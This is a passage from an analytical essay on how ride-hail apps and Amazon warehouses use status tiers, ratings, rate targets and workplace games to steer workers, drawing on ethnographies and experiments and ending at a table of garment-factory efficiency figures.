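Uber's rewards programme, Uber Pro, has four status levels called Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond (Uber, 2026). A driver earns a point for each trip, with extra points at certain times or places. To move up a level, she may also need to meet standards for her passenger rating, her safety score, and the shares of requests she accepts and cancels. Points return to zero every three months, so the programme influences how much she drives over that period. The acceptance standard also influences which trips she takes.

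Drivers at Gold and above earn 5 percent more on most ordinary trips in most places, so a trip that pays a Blue driver $12 pays a Gold driver $12.60. They also receive a larger share of the requests that go to one driver at a time. Diamond drivers join the front of the queue at participating airports. This priority costs Uber nothing because it moves one driver forward by moving others back, so it would disappear if every driver at the airport reached Diamond.

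Some rewards give drivers more control over their work. Platinum and Diamond drivers in some cities can restrict their trips to areas they choose for up to two hours a day. They can also use Destination Mode, which finds trips towards a place they choose, three times a day. Lyft's *Fuel your drive and your wallet* describes a similar system, which gives Silver drivers two location filters a day and Elite drivers six. Contractors are supposed to decide where they work, but these companies limit that freedom and give more of it to the drivers who most often accept the trips the software sends them.

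When Uber relaunched the programme in February, it said that Platinum and Diamond drivers could refuse trips in Destination Mode without ending the session, but that refusals would still lower their acceptance rate (Uber, 2026). Uber calculates that rate from the last 100 exclusive requests, including any the driver let expire. Each refusal therefore lowers the rate by one percentage point until the driver has received 100 newer requests. A driver just above her city's threshold has to weigh refusing a bad trip against the risk of losing her status.

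Lyft applies the same pressure through points. Under the programme described in *Introducing Bigger, Better Rewards* (2025), drivers receive one point for each dollar they earn, or up to three if they have a high acceptance rate. A driver who earns $1,500 in a month could collect 1,500 points or 4,500, depending on that rate. Tier points reset to zero each month, and drivers who have not reached Silver by then lose that month's points. Lyft stopped limiting points to busy hours because drivers said the limit was frustrating. This change gave drivers less reason to work at particular times, while the multiplier gave them more reason to accept each ride.

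Both companies present tiers as a reward for good service. Uber says its new version lowered the acceptance and cancellation standards for Gold to give drivers more flexibility. Passengers benefit when drivers refuse fewer trips, especially passengers with short or awkward journeys. But the driver gives up some of her ability to choose profitable work, and whether 5 percent makes up for that depends on the trips she would have refused. Uber does not guarantee that she will earn more than she did before the programme. It can change the rewards or requirements at any time without notice, and its interpretation of the rules is final.

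Uber may also give a driver a trial of a higher tier, after which she has to qualify for it in the normal way. The trial lets her find out whether the benefits are worth the effort, and it also gives her something to lose. The programme's terms don't show which of these affects drivers' behaviour more.

### Passengers as supervisors

Rosenblat and Stark describe Uber's passengers as middle managers. Uber has no supervisor in the car, so it asks passengers to rate the driver after each trip and uses the ratings to help decide which drivers may keep working. This costs Uber little and covers every trip, whereas an inspector could attend only a few. It also gives drivers a reason to be friendly, keep a clean car and follow the passenger's preferred route, without Uber appearing to order them to.

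A small share of low ratings can put a driver below the cutoff for keeping her account. A driver who averages 4.70 over her last 500 rated trips has a total of 2,350 stars. If the cutoff in her city is 4.60, she needs 2,300. Each time a one-star rating replaces a five-star rating, she loses four stars. The thirteenth such replacement lowers her total to 2,298 and her average to 4.596, and she can lose her account. Those 13 ratings are 2.6 percent of the 500, and each stays in her average until she has received 500 newer ones.

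Mild disappointment can have the same result. If 51 passengers give her four stars where earlier ones gave five, her average falls to 4.598. Many people would consider four out of five a good mark, and some drivers put up signs in their cars explaining that it is a failing one.

Each low rating lowers a driver's average more when the driver has fewer ratings. Rosenblat and Stark found that some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on their last 25 or 50 trips. Over 25 trips, three one-star ratings and 22 five-star ratings produce an average of 4.52. In the system's early form, drivers could also get low ratings for things they did not control, such as surge fares, because passengers could not rate the app separately.

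Uber has since softened this. In slides prepared for Minnesota officials, Uber (2023) set the minimum for Minneapolis and St Paul at 4.5 and said it removed low ratings given because of price, traffic or other things outside a driver's control. With that cutoff, the driver in the example would lose her account after 26 replacements instead of 13. Under the current policy, described in *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, Uber also excludes ratings from passengers it considers overly negative or biased, though drivers have to trust it to recognise which passengers were unfair. It warns drivers who are approaching the limit, and some who lose their accounts may be able to return after taking a course.

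Refusing work used to put a driver's account at risk more directly. In 2015 Uber typically required drivers to accept 80 or 90 percent of requests, and in San Francisco it allowed them to cancel no more than 5 percent. A driver who accepted a trip without knowing its destination could travel 15 minutes to carry someone half a mile. On a minimum fare of $5 in Savannah, Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the rest, which left the driver with at most $3.20 before paying for fuel.

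Uber now warns drivers about low acceptance rates but does not deactivate them for it, according to Ridesharing Driver. Much of the pressure to accept has moved into the status programme, where drivers who refuse trips lose benefits rather than their livelihood. This is an improvement for someone who drives on Saturdays and ignores her tier, but less of one for a full-time driver who depends on the extra pay and airport priority. Cancelling is riskier than refusing, because Uber counts it as fraud, and can close the account, when a driver accepts trips without intending to complete them or causes passengers to cancel.

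Low ratings are only one reason drivers are deactivated. Uber says the most common reasons are expired documents and failed identity checks, in which a driver's live photo doesn't match the one on file. It promises that manual reviews "will always play a role", but not that a person will examine each case. Drivers can usually request a review through the app and submit evidence such as a dashcam recording. In Colorado, where state law requires companies to publish their rules, Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) gives drivers written notice and 30 days to appeal. Uber commits to answering within 14 days unless circumstances outside its control cause a delay. A driver with a car payment due may struggle to go two weeks without income, so even one who expects to win an appeal has good reason to keep passengers happy.

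### Assistants that plan the shift

Both companies have begun to combine these separate signals into advice. Lyft introduced its Earnings Assistant in 2025. A driver sets an earnings target for the day, and the software plans how to reach it. The plan accounts for her schedule, traffic, airport arrivals and bonus hours, and the app sends notifications to keep her on course, according to AIM Research's *Lyft’s New AI Feature Could Transform the Future of Gig Work*. Lyft says the aim is to reduce guesswork. Drivers once saw an earnings figure as they were leaving, but now a driver chooses the figure herself and the app can plan her whole day around it.

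Uber's version, Uber Assistant, uses large language models to answer drivers' questions, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of its work for the company. Drivers can ask whether the airport is worth the journey, for example, or whether to switch to deliveries at lunchtime. Hundreds of thousands of American drivers had access to a trial version by May 2026. Dharmin Parikh, Uber's director of product management, said the company wanted drivers to "make better decisions for themselves". He said that learning how the platform works can take several hundred trips, but that drivers can learn quickly from the assistant.

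That could help newcomers in particular. But a driver can't check advice about the airport with simple arithmetic, as she can the terms of a quest. If Uber is short of cars there, sending 50 drivers may suit the company and its passengers even if the last 20 to arrive wait an hour. OpenAI's account lists repeat use, better use of time and "more productive time on the platform" among the results, but gives no figures for drivers' hourly earnings when they followed the advice.

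## How warehouse software sets the pace and adds games

Warehouse software mainly influences how fast people work, because the employer already sets their hours and tasks. Amazon expects pickers, packers and stowers to meet a set rate, and at some sites it has added video games that advance as workers complete those tasks.

### From scan to rate

Much of what outsiders know about how Amazon counts work comes from its workers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of research in which Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. She did not observe work inside the warehouses or interview any managers, so the study's figures for targets and penalties reflect workers' understanding of the rules.

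A worker logs in by scanning the barcode on her badge. Every item, shelf and workstation also has a barcode, as do the plastic bins, called totes, that carry the goods. A stower, who shelves incoming goods, scans each item and then the shelf it is going on. A picker, who collects the goods customers have ordered, scans the tote, the location and the item. The scans record who handled which item, where and when. The software uses them to calculate the worker's rate and the time between scans, which workers call "scan to scan".

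According to forum posts, newly hired pickers are expected to pick a little over 200 items an hour, or one about every 18 seconds. The expected rate in peak season is 420, or one in under nine seconds. A screen at the workstation shows the worker her current rate. One worker disliked having it in view all day because it went up and down constantly and was not very accurate. Another recalled that a manager at one warehouse would treat 99.6 percent of the target (12 items short on a target of 3,000 a shift) as underperformance unless the worker had an excuse.

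If a worker goes too long without scanning, the system records "time off task". Workers put the limit at two to five minutes. A manager may then ask what happened, and can clear the record or give a warning. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Some workers learned about the tracking only by accident. One worked it out in his first week, when managers told him how many packages he had handled and he wondered how they knew.

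Amazon says it gives "dedicated coaching" to people who fall short, according to Digital Trends. But a manager working from the same data as the software may add little. Maju Kuruvilla, a former Amazon engineering executive cited by BloombergQuint, said the company had noticed several years earlier that bosses sometimes became little more than "faces behind laptops".

### Where the record and the work differ

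The system tracks receiving, stowing, picking and packing closely because workers scan items as they do these jobs, which they call direct tasks. Restocking a station, clearing away empty totes or training a colleague produces few or no scans, so somebody has to enter a code by hand to explain the time. A worker who trained others told Cheon that trainers appeared to be doing nothing in the computer system.

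Records of direct work can also be wrong. When a conveyor stops, the packers beside it have nothing to scan, and one worker said the lost time counted against her. Someone who packs 300 items an hour packs 50 fewer during a ten-minute stoppage. Scanners sometimes log people out mid-task. Another worker's record showed an hour's break that never happened. The managers accepted the correction, which the worker attributed to being on decent terms with them. The worker thought others might have had more trouble.

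Even an accurate count can be misleading, because a popcorn machine and a chocolate bar each count as one item. One worker also said that the 15-minute breaks counted towards the rate, so people had to make up the time. If the target were 300 items an hour over a ten-hour shift with two such breaks, a worker would have nine and a half hours to pick 3,000 items and would need to average about 316 an hour.

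Managers can edit the record, and they have their own figure to protect, throughput, which is the total number of items divided by the total hours worked. One worker said that managers hid hours in the system to keep this figure from looking bad. If a team handles 30,000 items in 100 hours, its throughput is 300 items an hour. A manager who moves ten of those hours to another code raises it to 333, although nobody has worked faster. Workers also have tricks for improving a rate.

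A low rate may therefore mean a slow worker, a broken conveyor, a run of heavy goods or a manager who didn't believe an explanation. People on the floor can often tell which, but software that has only the scan data can't. This will matter more if Amazon gives AI a larger part in running its warehouses. In *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, an announcement on Amazon's site, Greenawalt (2025) describes Eluna as an AI agent that helps the people who run Amazon's operations make better-informed decisions. The announcement doesn't establish that Eluna uses individual workers' rates. An agent that did use them would need some way to learn about problems such as a broken conveyor, which workers now explain to their managers in person.

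### Picks and stows as moves in a game

Amazon's FC Games programme is named after the "fulfillment center", the company's term for a warehouse. *‘MissionRacer’* (Bensinger, 2019), a Washington Post report, describes how the games work. Robots bring shelves to a picker at a workstation, and a light or a screen shows her which item to take. When she puts it in a bin, the scanning equipment registers the completed task, and so does a game on a small screen. In MissionRacer, her picks drive a car around a track. In other games, players race dragons or build a castle together. The titles include Dragon Duel, CastleCrafter and PicksInSpace. The graphics reminded workers of early Nintendo games.

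Since the moves in the game are real picks and stows, a player has to work faster to win a race. The software can run contests between individuals, teams or whole floors. By 2021 there were up to six games. One was Tamazilla, a play on the Tamagotchi digital pet, and some others compared workers' scores with those at other warehouses, according to a Verge report quoted by ASI Central (2021).

The rewards in 2019 were mostly points and virtual badges. Two years later, players could use their winnings to buy virtual narwhals, dinosaurs and penguins. The Hustle reports that Amazon said these rewards had no monetary value and no bearing on a worker's performance. Amazon also issues Swag Bucks, a company currency that buys Amazon-branded clothes and stickers. Vice, summarising other reporting, says that workers receive Swag Bucks for time served, good performance and hitting productivity targets.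 Swag Bucks were not a standard prize in the games, but workers in at least one warehouse used high game scores to press managers for extra ones. A manager could therefore learn a worker's score even if the company did not collect it.

Amazon started offering the games at one warehouse in late 2017. By May 2019 they were in five warehouses, including ones in suburban Seattle and near Manchester, England, and hundreds of people were playing for hours a day. In March 2021 The Information reported a major expansion that had already brought the games to dozens of warehouses in at least 20 American states. Since then, Amazon does not appear to have announced either an end to FC Games or a further expansion, and it is unclear whether the programme was still running in 2026. The company does sometimes end projects quietly. By February 2026, for example, it had stopped using Blue Jay, the robotic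 system it had unveiled alongside Eluna four months earlier.

Amazon introduced the games after workers complained that automation made them feel like cogs in a bigger machine. Workers who spoke to Bensinger anonymously for fear of reprisals said the games relieved the tedium, which fits Burawoy's account of why machinists played at making out. An Amazon spokesman said in 2021 that employees enjoyed having the option and could switch games, play anonymously or not play at all. One worker was more critical and compared the programme to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people live inside a game and earn "merits" to pay for their needs.

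Amazon has also tried to improve workers' mood without a game. A photograph in 404 Media's *Amazon Tells Warehouse Workers to Close Their Eyes and Think Happy Thoughts* shows a warehouse screen with instructions for workers on "savoring" something that makes them happy. The exercise doesn't involve handling parcels, so it is less connected to output than a race is.

One picker told Bensinger that the racing game had at times spurred her to nearly 500 items an hour. Workers at several sites said Amazon required close to 400. At Amazon's US minimum wage, then $15 an hour, picking labour cost 3.75 cents an item at 400 items an hour and 3 cents at 500. The extra hundred items would have cost Amazon $3.75 at the slower pace, and the picker received points for them. She may have thought that a fair exchange for a less boring hour. But she described only her best hours, and there is no record of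 how many items she would have picked without the game.

The effect may not last either. Jane McGonigal, a game designer who has studied games at work, told Bensinger that people enjoy competition only for a short time. It becomes less fun once they start to fall behind their colleagues, and can even be counterproductive.

### Whether fast play raises the target

A picker who ignores MissionRacer still has to make rate, and her colleagues' racing may make that harder.

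If Amazon bases targets on earlier rates in warehouses where people play the games, as Wood found it did elsewhere, the players' extra speed helps set the next target. In an invented example, 100 pickers average 300 items an hour and the employer sets the target at 90 percent of the average, or 270. Forty of them start playing and speed up by 10 percent, to 330. The average rises to 312 and the next target to about 281. A colleague who never plays and picks a steady 275 met the old target but misses the new one.

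A worker can suffer even if her target doesn't change. If managers speak to the slowest tenth of the workforce, as they did at one British site, she can fall into that group because other people got faster. Bensinger similarly said in 2019 that workers who avoided the games might appear to be straggling.

Amazon said it did not monitor game results or penalise anyone for not taking part. Even if that is true, the problem remains, because the company doesn't need the game's scores. The scanners record the same picks under the worker's badge, and items she picks during a race count towards her rate like any others, even if she plays anonymously. For the same reason, *Vice* probably overstates the case when it describes the games as giving Amazon more information about productivity, since the scanners were already recording it.

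There is no public evidence that playing the games has raised workers' targets. Targets did rise steeply in the 2010s. Workers at several sites told Bensinger that Amazon had required 100 items an hour, then 300, and later nearly 400. But over the same period, robots began bringing shelves to pickers who had previously walked miles a day, and most warehouses had no games. Amazon declined to discuss its targets. Determining whether the games had an effect would require either the formula for setting targets or the targets from before and after the games arrived, both at sites that got them and at similar sites that didn't.

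Gabe Zichermann, a gamification consultant, warned Bensinger that employers can also raise targets within the game itself. An employer that awards a gold star for resolving 20 customers' problems can later require 22 or 25, and the player may not notice because companies usually keep the game's algorithm secret. He was speaking of such games in general and had no evidence that Amazon had done this.

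A ceiling like the one Burawoy's machinists enforced on one another helps keep management from finding out how fast people can work, whereas a leaderboard encourages workers to show it. Even if Amazon's pickers agreed on a limit, the scanners would expose any spare capacity the first time someone exceeded it in a race. Players know that the game runs on their own speed, but a worker who can't find out how Amazon sets her target doesn't know what she may be giving up by playing. Her choice to play is therefore less informed than Amazon suggests when it describes the game as completely optional.

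### Games at other employers

Target has used a game to get its cashiers to scan products faster, Zichermann told Bensinger. Like Amazon's, it rewards the speed of an action that the employer's equipment already counts. Zebra Technologies, which supplies mobile computers and printers to warehouses, promotes competitions and prizes as a way to get more done in warehouses. A vendor's marketing is poor evidence of how many employers use such competitions and prizes or whether they work.

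Warehouse games can reward things other than speed. Heineken, the brewer, wanted its forklift drivers to take better care of their trucks because damage was costing £90,000 a year. Cardiff University's *A Game of Warehousing* describes a leaderboard that gave drivers points for maintenance, with monthly and annual awards, and reports that annual maintenance costs fell by 95 percent. Heineken had also built cleaning and maintenance stations and renovated the trucks before the game began, and either change could account for much of the saving. Still, winning this contest makes a driver's truck safer without making her colleagues drive faster.

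## Ethnography: what drivers and warehouse workers say and do

Ethnographers study work by spending a long time among the people who do it, and sometimes by taking the job themselves, as Burawoy did. Several have studied ride-hail drivers, food couriers and Amazon warehouse workers. They report how workers experience bonuses, ratings and targets. They also describe games and workarounds that workers have invented, many of which still give the company at least as much work as before.

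### A hundred small choices

Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at the Wharton School, has spent seven years on an ethnography of ride-hailing, according to her Data & Society profile. She drove part-time for three years and told Knowledge at Wharton that she never spoke to an Uber employee. Her 2024 paper on the "good bad" job argues that algorithmic management obtains drivers' consent through "constant and confined choices". By consent she means that people comply with rules enthusiastically. She explained the idea in an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, which Knowledge at Wharton republished.

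Drivers make choices constantly because the software breaks the job into so many steps. A driver might complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. For example, a driver might work for an hour as follows, without anyone giving her an order. At five o'clock she opens the app and sees a busy area ten minutes away. She can go there or stay where she is. A request arrives from a passenger nine minutes away, and she lets it expire. She takes the next one and decides whether to follow the app's route. After the drop-off she rates the passenger, checks how many trips she still needs for a bonus and looks at the request already on her screen. By six o'clock she has gone through most of these steps again with a second passenger.

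The choices are confined because the company decides what the options are. A driver can refuse a $7 fare, but she can't ask for $9. When she decides whether to drive to a busy area, she can't find out how many other drivers are heading there.

Some of the drivers Cameron studied followed the app's suggestions closely, hoping this would benefit them. Others tried to game it by switching the app on and off, or by declining several requests in a row to push up surge prices. Both approaches gave drivers a sense of choice, which Cameron calls small but "very real". They also kept drivers online, which the company needs. Cameron calls this a "good bad job", meaning work whose attractions hide serious structural problems.

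This explains how a driver can spend years outwitting an app and still keep working for the company. It is less clear that the choices cause the consent. Cameron says that most app workers enjoy the work or at least think it better than their alternatives, but enjoying a job is different from preferring it to the alternatives. A driver who stays because the local warehouse pays less may not have been won over by anything in the app. To test whether the choices cause consent, a researcher would need to compare her with drivers whose app gave them fewer choices. If following the app and gaming it both count as consent, drivers who have quit are the most likely to contradict the theory.

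### Two ways to win at driving

An earlier paper, Cameron's *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), reports on four years of research. She drew on 136 interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, 160 hours of driving, and 112 rides as a passenger. She concludes that drivers, who rarely meet a colleague or a manager, make the job meaningful by turning it into one of two games.

In the relational game, a driver wins by giving passengers a good ride. One driver kept three phone chargers, water, an umbrella and two blankets in his car, and once fed summer sausage to two hungry football fans stuck in traffic. Drivers kept score with their ratings, which everyone Cameron interviewed could recite to the second decimal place. One driver spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9 for fun. The company required only a rating in the mid-fours, and Cameron found that the extra tenth brought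 no concrete benefit. Drivers who played this game did not report larger tips either.

These drivers also tended to trust the app's prompts about where and when to work, though they did not know how the software produced them. One attributed his earnings to "God and the algorithm". The operator therefore got drivers who were both friendly and obedient, and high ratings encouraged both behaviours.

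In *Chasing the Pink*, Sarah Mason (2019) describes playing a similar game as a Lyft driver in Los Angeles. She started in 2016 and completed more than 2,200 rides. One week her rating fell from 4.91 to 4.79 without explanation, and she felt sick. Lyft averaged the last 100 ratings, so three angry passengers could have caused the whole drop. She stocked the car with water, breakfast bars and sweets, washed it every other day, and kept driving until her rating reached 4.93. She lost money doing this, even though, she writes, a rating above 4.6 affected only her sense of her own worth.

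This is close to the example a sceptic of Burawoy's theory would ask for, of a worker who puts effort into a game that doesn't pay. The higher rating did give her some protection, since at 4.91 she could receive seven one-star ratings and stay above 4.6, compared with four at 4.79, but probably not enough to justify a car wash every other day.

In the other game Cameron describes, the efficiency game, a driver wins by making the most money in the least time. Players discouraged conversation, refused to stop at fast-food restaurants and declined distant pickups. Some put a bag on the front seat to keep passengers in the back, as Cameron often did. They kept spreadsheets and ledgers because the app left out fuel, waiting time and the car's loss of value.

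Cameron found that drivers playing this game did not see themselves as skilful or successful. They could never be sure they were winning, because they couldn't tell whether the software had given them the best rides. The app displayed a rating to two decimal places, which constantly reassured drivers who cared about what the company measured. It didn't show hourly earnings after costs, so drivers who cared about profit had to work it out at home. An operator can thus influence what workers try to achieve by choosing what to show them.

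Some of these drivers believed the software was working against them. One complained that when he had completed 67 trips and needed three more for a bonus, he would get a 50-minute ride at four in the morning. He thought the company had programmed the app to make the bonus as hard as possible to reach. Interviews can't establish that the company did this, and a driver who needs short trips is especially likely to notice the long ones.

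The two games probably don't correspond to two separate kinds of driver, since several of Cameron's numbered interviewees appear on both sides. Driver 26 decorated her car with unicorns and praised the freedom of the job, but mocked the platform's badges and demanded cash instead. Driver 14, an immigrant from Central Asia, credited the job with improving his English but said he saw nothing good in its future. He later passed a test to become a city bus driver. Cameron says most drivers described playing mainly one game, though some stopped after a bad experience.

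Driver 19, who had years of good ratings, was one of them. He called himself the company's partner until it temporarily banned him over a dubious complaint. The company let him back, but he said he now understood what kind of situation he was in, and he soon left.

### Pride and compulsion

Vasudevan and Chan (2022), in *Gamification and work games*, examined how drivers responded to Uber's app after its 2018 redesign. They read 157 threads from 2018 to 2020 on the drivers' forum UberPeople.net and studied 44 screenshots and 16 tutorial videos that drivers had posted, but they didn't interview anyone. They reworded the posts they quote to protect the drivers, so the quotations keep the meaning but not the exact wording.

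They found two ways of working, which they call grinding and oppositional play. Grinding is a video game term for repeating a dull task to earn a reward. A driver who grinds takes Uber's quests and status tiers as her own goals and works through them. One driver spent nearly a week on a single quest. Another described entering a state of mind in which time passed unnoticed, and a third said the job felt like an addiction and had led them to take on quests that weren't worth the work.

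Vasudevan and Chan compare this to the "zone" that gamblers enter at video gambling machines. The comparison captures how some drivers felt, but a long night of repetitive driving might produce the same state without any quest, and we can't tell from forum posts which was the cause.

Mason had the same trouble separating her own motives. She sometimes drove more than 50 hours a week for a Lyft bonus and accepted rides that felt dangerous, including one with a very drunk and agitated passenger. She needed the money, but she also wanted to beat the game. She had studied Burawoy's account of how such games work and was still drawn in: "It works on me, even though I know better." If other drivers are like her, telling workers how a feature steers them may be more honest without making the feature much less effective.

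The couriers in Ürmössy's *Consent and Resistance* (2024) describe a similar mixture of pride and compulsion. Ürmössy studied the food delivery company Foodpanda in Budapest between September 2021 and March 2022. She worked as a bicycle courier for 25 hours and interviewed seven couriers chosen for their different levels of experience.

Foodpanda sorted couriers into ten groups by performance every two weeks, and those in higher groups chose their shifts earlier. On certain days it also offered a bonus called the Panda challenge, usually to overcome shortages of couriers in bad weather or on holidays. Couriers learned of a challenge only the day before. Ten deliveries in a day earned about €6 extra, and 50 earned about €130. The bonus therefore rose from about 60 cents a delivery to about €2.60, but 50 deliveries usually took 12 to 16 hours.

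One courier, Archibald (the names are pseudonyms), stayed out for 14 hours on a challenge day. He said he wanted to outdo a friend who had once made 49 deliveries, and had told the friend he would make 52. He may well have meant it, but 52 deliveries also earned him the full bonus, so we can't tell from his story whether rivalry alone would have kept him working that long.

Gregory worked 85 to 100 hours a week. When he started, being in the top group mattered to him more than anything, and he said this was practically how he had ruined a relationship. He called the ranking addictive but also fair, and said he needed its strictness to manage his life. He earned over €2,600 a month, or roughly €6 to €7 an hour based on the hours he reported. Otto, who worked 35 hours a week, earned about €900 a month, or almost €6 an hour, so Gregory's devotion had brought him many more hours of work but not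 much more pay per hour.

Couriers called colleagues in the top groups maniacs and also legends. When asked what they would change about how Foodpanda organised the work, only one of the seven wanted to remove the app's addictive features, and Gregory wasn't sure he would change anything. Money explains part of this acceptance. Another courier, Benedict, said his alternative was three-shift factory work, and Archibald said health care paid less than a quarter as much. The timing of the interviews probably matters too, because there were plenty of shifts in winter and couriers didn't need to care about their rank. They might have described the system less calmly in summer, when they competed for shifts.

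### Playing against the app

Vasudevan and Chan's other category, oppositional play, covers drivers who use the app's features in ways Uber did not intend. One game, which drivers named Mario Karting after the racing video game, exploited a change to surge pay. Uber had stopped multiplying the fare and instead gave drivers a fixed sum that they could apply to their next trip. Drivers entered a surge area to collect the sum, then left for a neighbouring town and used it on a short, ordinary trip. They chose short trips because a $6 surge adds 75 percent to an $8 fare but only 15 percent to a $40 one.

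In longhauling, a driver took a route several miles longer than the one the app suggested, preferably one that took no more time. Uber had already fixed the passenger's price but paid the driver for the extra miles, so the money came out of the company's share. Some drivers who did this posted screenshots with Uber's loss circled. In shuffling, a driver waited near the pickup point but avoided the passenger for five minutes, then collected a $5 no-show fee that the passenger paid. Other drivers on the forum condemned shuffling as unfair to honest drivers and likely to get everyone into trouble.

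Cherry-picking, or accepting only profitable trips, was harder to do without helping Uber. Drivers could see a trip's length and direction before accepting it only if they belonged to Uber Pro and, outside California, had accepted at least 85 percent of requests. One driver accepted almost all other requests to be able to refuse short airport rides.

Vasudevan and Chan conclude that even oppositional players ultimately consent to Uber's rules, because the company sets the conditions and can close their accounts. That conclusion fits cherry-picking well but longhauling badly, since a driver who takes money from the company on every trip is not cooperating with its aims merely by driving for it. Whether resistance serves the company depends on the trick. The forum posts are not evidence of which tricks were common, and Vasudevan and Chan acknowledge that they did not measure how many drivers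 ground or gamed.

The Budapest couriers' tricks varied in the same way. The app showed them only a code when an order arrived, the restaurant's address once they accepted, and the customer's address only after they picked up the food. Experienced couriers learned the restaurants' codes, which took two or three months of intensive work, and declined orders likely to involve a long ride. A few went further, and one, Archibald, once reported four flat tyres in a day to avoid uphill deliveries. He did this because he could complete two or three short deliveries in the time one long ride took, so Foodpanda lost one delivery and may have gained two. Some couriers also bet money and trays of beer on who could deliver the most, a contest that cost Foodpanda nothing.

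Few of these tricks required workers to act together. Mason describes Lyft drivers in a Facebook group proposing to log off at the same moment, shortly before the bars closed, so that the shortage of cars would raise fares. She never saw this work. In November 2021 an open letter urged Foodpanda's couriers to boycott work for a day. Archibald expected that the company could defeat a boycott by announcing a Panda challenge, because even couriers who had planned to stay home would go out for the bonus.

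### Tricks in the warehouse

The Amazon workers Cheon and Erickson studied had tricks too. The research began in September 2020, and the 16 interviews lasted 81 minutes on average. Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to Burawoy's work games and sort them by how far the worker accepts the employer's rules.

In active consenting-resistance, workers accept the target but deceive the system that measures it. A worker with ten copies of a book to shelve is supposed to scan a copy and the shelf, put that copy away, and repeat. Instead he scans one copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten copies away at once, and the system records him as extremely fast. In passive consenting-resistance, workers quietly break a rule while keeping up their output. For example, their workstations have no chairs, so they sit on cases of bottled water for a few minutes. In the third form, non-consenting resistance,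 workers don't cooperate in this way. Some used a fake GPS app to clock in remotely and then arrived late.

The first form and the third can be hard to tell apart. Cheon and Erickson count going to the toilet and back within the two or three minutes the system allows as winning a small game, and hiding in the toilet as refusing to play. A worker who hurries back to avoid a warning may not feel that she is playing a game. Her case supports Minotakis, who puts more weight on surveillance than on consent. The book trick is better evidence for Cheon and Erickson, because the worker was proud of it.

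They also argue that most of the tricks suit management because they keep productivity rates high. This is partly right, but a high recorded rate doesn't always mean that a lot of work was done. The book trick may save real time. In another trick, virtual picking, a worker prints the barcodes for a shelf and an item and scans them without first walking to the shelf, which can make her look faster than she is. If Amazon uses such records to set targets, her trick could raise everyone's targets, just as fast play in the warehouse games could. Miscounting the books would also put errors into the inventory, and one worker described mismatches between Amazon's records and its online store as the company's biggest problem.

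Some tricks pass a bad route to another worker. When the system gives a picker a route with items far apart, she can log out for five minutes until it assigns the route to someone else, then log back in and hope for a better one. Other tricks depend on friendship. One stower would ask a colleague at the next station to scan an item for him while he was away, so that the system did not record time off task. But Cheon and Erickson found little organised resistance. Workers rarely had time to talk on the job and learned most of their tricks online.

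### Who stays long enough to be interviewed

Most ride-hail drivers last less than six months, according to estimates Cameron cites, and between 40 and 70 percent leave each year. The drivers in her sample had been working for 14 months on average when she first interviewed them. She met about half of them by hailing rides, so people who drive long hours and stay for years are probably overrepresented.

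Suppose ten people start driving every month, and eight quit after three months while two stay for two years. Once the numbers settle, there will be 24 short-term drivers and 48 long-term drivers on the road. A researcher who hails cars at random will find that about two-thirds of the drivers she meets are long-term, even though only a fifth of recruits stay that long.

Workers who stay presumably like the work more, need it more or have found a way to make it pay, so interviews with them may overstate how well games and small choices keep people engaged. But unhappiness is not the only reason people leave. Driver 19 left after an unfair ban, whereas driver 14 had found a route to a better job. Cameron interviewed 44 of her 63 drivers again 18 to 24 months later, which let her observe some of these changes. The drivers she could not interview again may have had different experiences.

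Forums have other biases. Vasudevan and Chan chose threads with at least 50 comments, which favours subjects that drivers argue about. In one forum poll, more than 75 percent of participants called Uber Pro worthless, but drivers who were content with it had less reason to vote.

Amazon workers were hard to recruit. Many did not believe that Cheon was independent of the company. Others mentioned their non-disclosure agreements or said they had no energy to talk, even for payment. The most frightened and the most exhausted workers are therefore likely missing from her interviews. Of the 16 people who took part, 13 were in their twenties. Cheon and Erickson also suspect that workers kept some of their tricks to themselves.

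Better recruitment would still not show what these workers would have done without the bonuses, ratings and targets. Cameron tried a small version of that comparison on herself, chasing surges and bonuses on some days, and on others ignoring surges and not looking at her earnings until she had finished. This helped her understand the job, but she knew what she was testing and, unlike nearly all of her interviewees, did not depend on the money.

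## Experiments: do games, feedback and prompts change how people work?

A company can run a better comparison than Cameron's by randomly choosing which workers get a game or display. If the groups are large, they should contain similar shares of people who are short of money, fond of contests or new to the job, so any later difference in their work probably comes from the feature. Few companies publish such experiments, and some of the figures companies have released come from less rigorous comparisons.

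### Showing workers their own output

The Tauber Institute's *Amazon North America Customer Fulfillment FC Games Use Case Expansion* (2017) describes a University of Michigan project with Amazon on the dullness of warehouse jobs, which the project team linked to high turnover and stagnant output. The team ran competitions among stowers at a warehouse in Kent, Washington. Workers found the games fun but were engaged by seeing their own performance improve during the day, so the team tested just showing people how they were doing instead. Stowing productivity rose by 4.91 percent. In an earlier study of pickers, a similar change had raised productivity by 3.40 percent and cut errors by 11.35 percent.

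For someone who stows 300 items an hour, a 4.91 percent increase is about 15 more items an hour. The team projected that Amazon would save over $50 million a year if it made the change throughout its network, and recommended doing so immediately. The team also estimated savings of more than $500 million for 2018 to 2020, which would be hard to reach without a much larger network.

The percentages are more precise than the evidence supports. The project summary does not say how many people took part, for how long, or whether anyone compared them with stowers who had no display. It also gives no productivity figure for the floor games, so it can't show that the display raised productivity more than they did. Amazon's workers had targets to meet, so some may have sped up because they could see they were about to miss one.

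Ranganathan and Benson (2020), in *A Numbers Game*, came closer to separating the effect of seeing a productivity figure from the effect of the pay or supervision tied to it. They studied a clothing factory in India where managers installed scanners on three of the 12 production lines in late 2012. Each worker scanned a tag on a garment before sewing it, and a screen showed her how many pieces she had finished and her "efficiency", the expected time for the task divided by the time she took. She earned the same daily wage whatever the screen showed. Workers knew that their supervisors, who could see the figures only on a computer on another floor, didn't use them.

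| Average efficiency | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouser lines with scanners | 64.2% | 73.0% | +8.8 |
| Trouser lines without | 59.4% | 60.1% | +0.7 |
| Jacket line with scanners | 68.8% | 63.9% | −4.9 |
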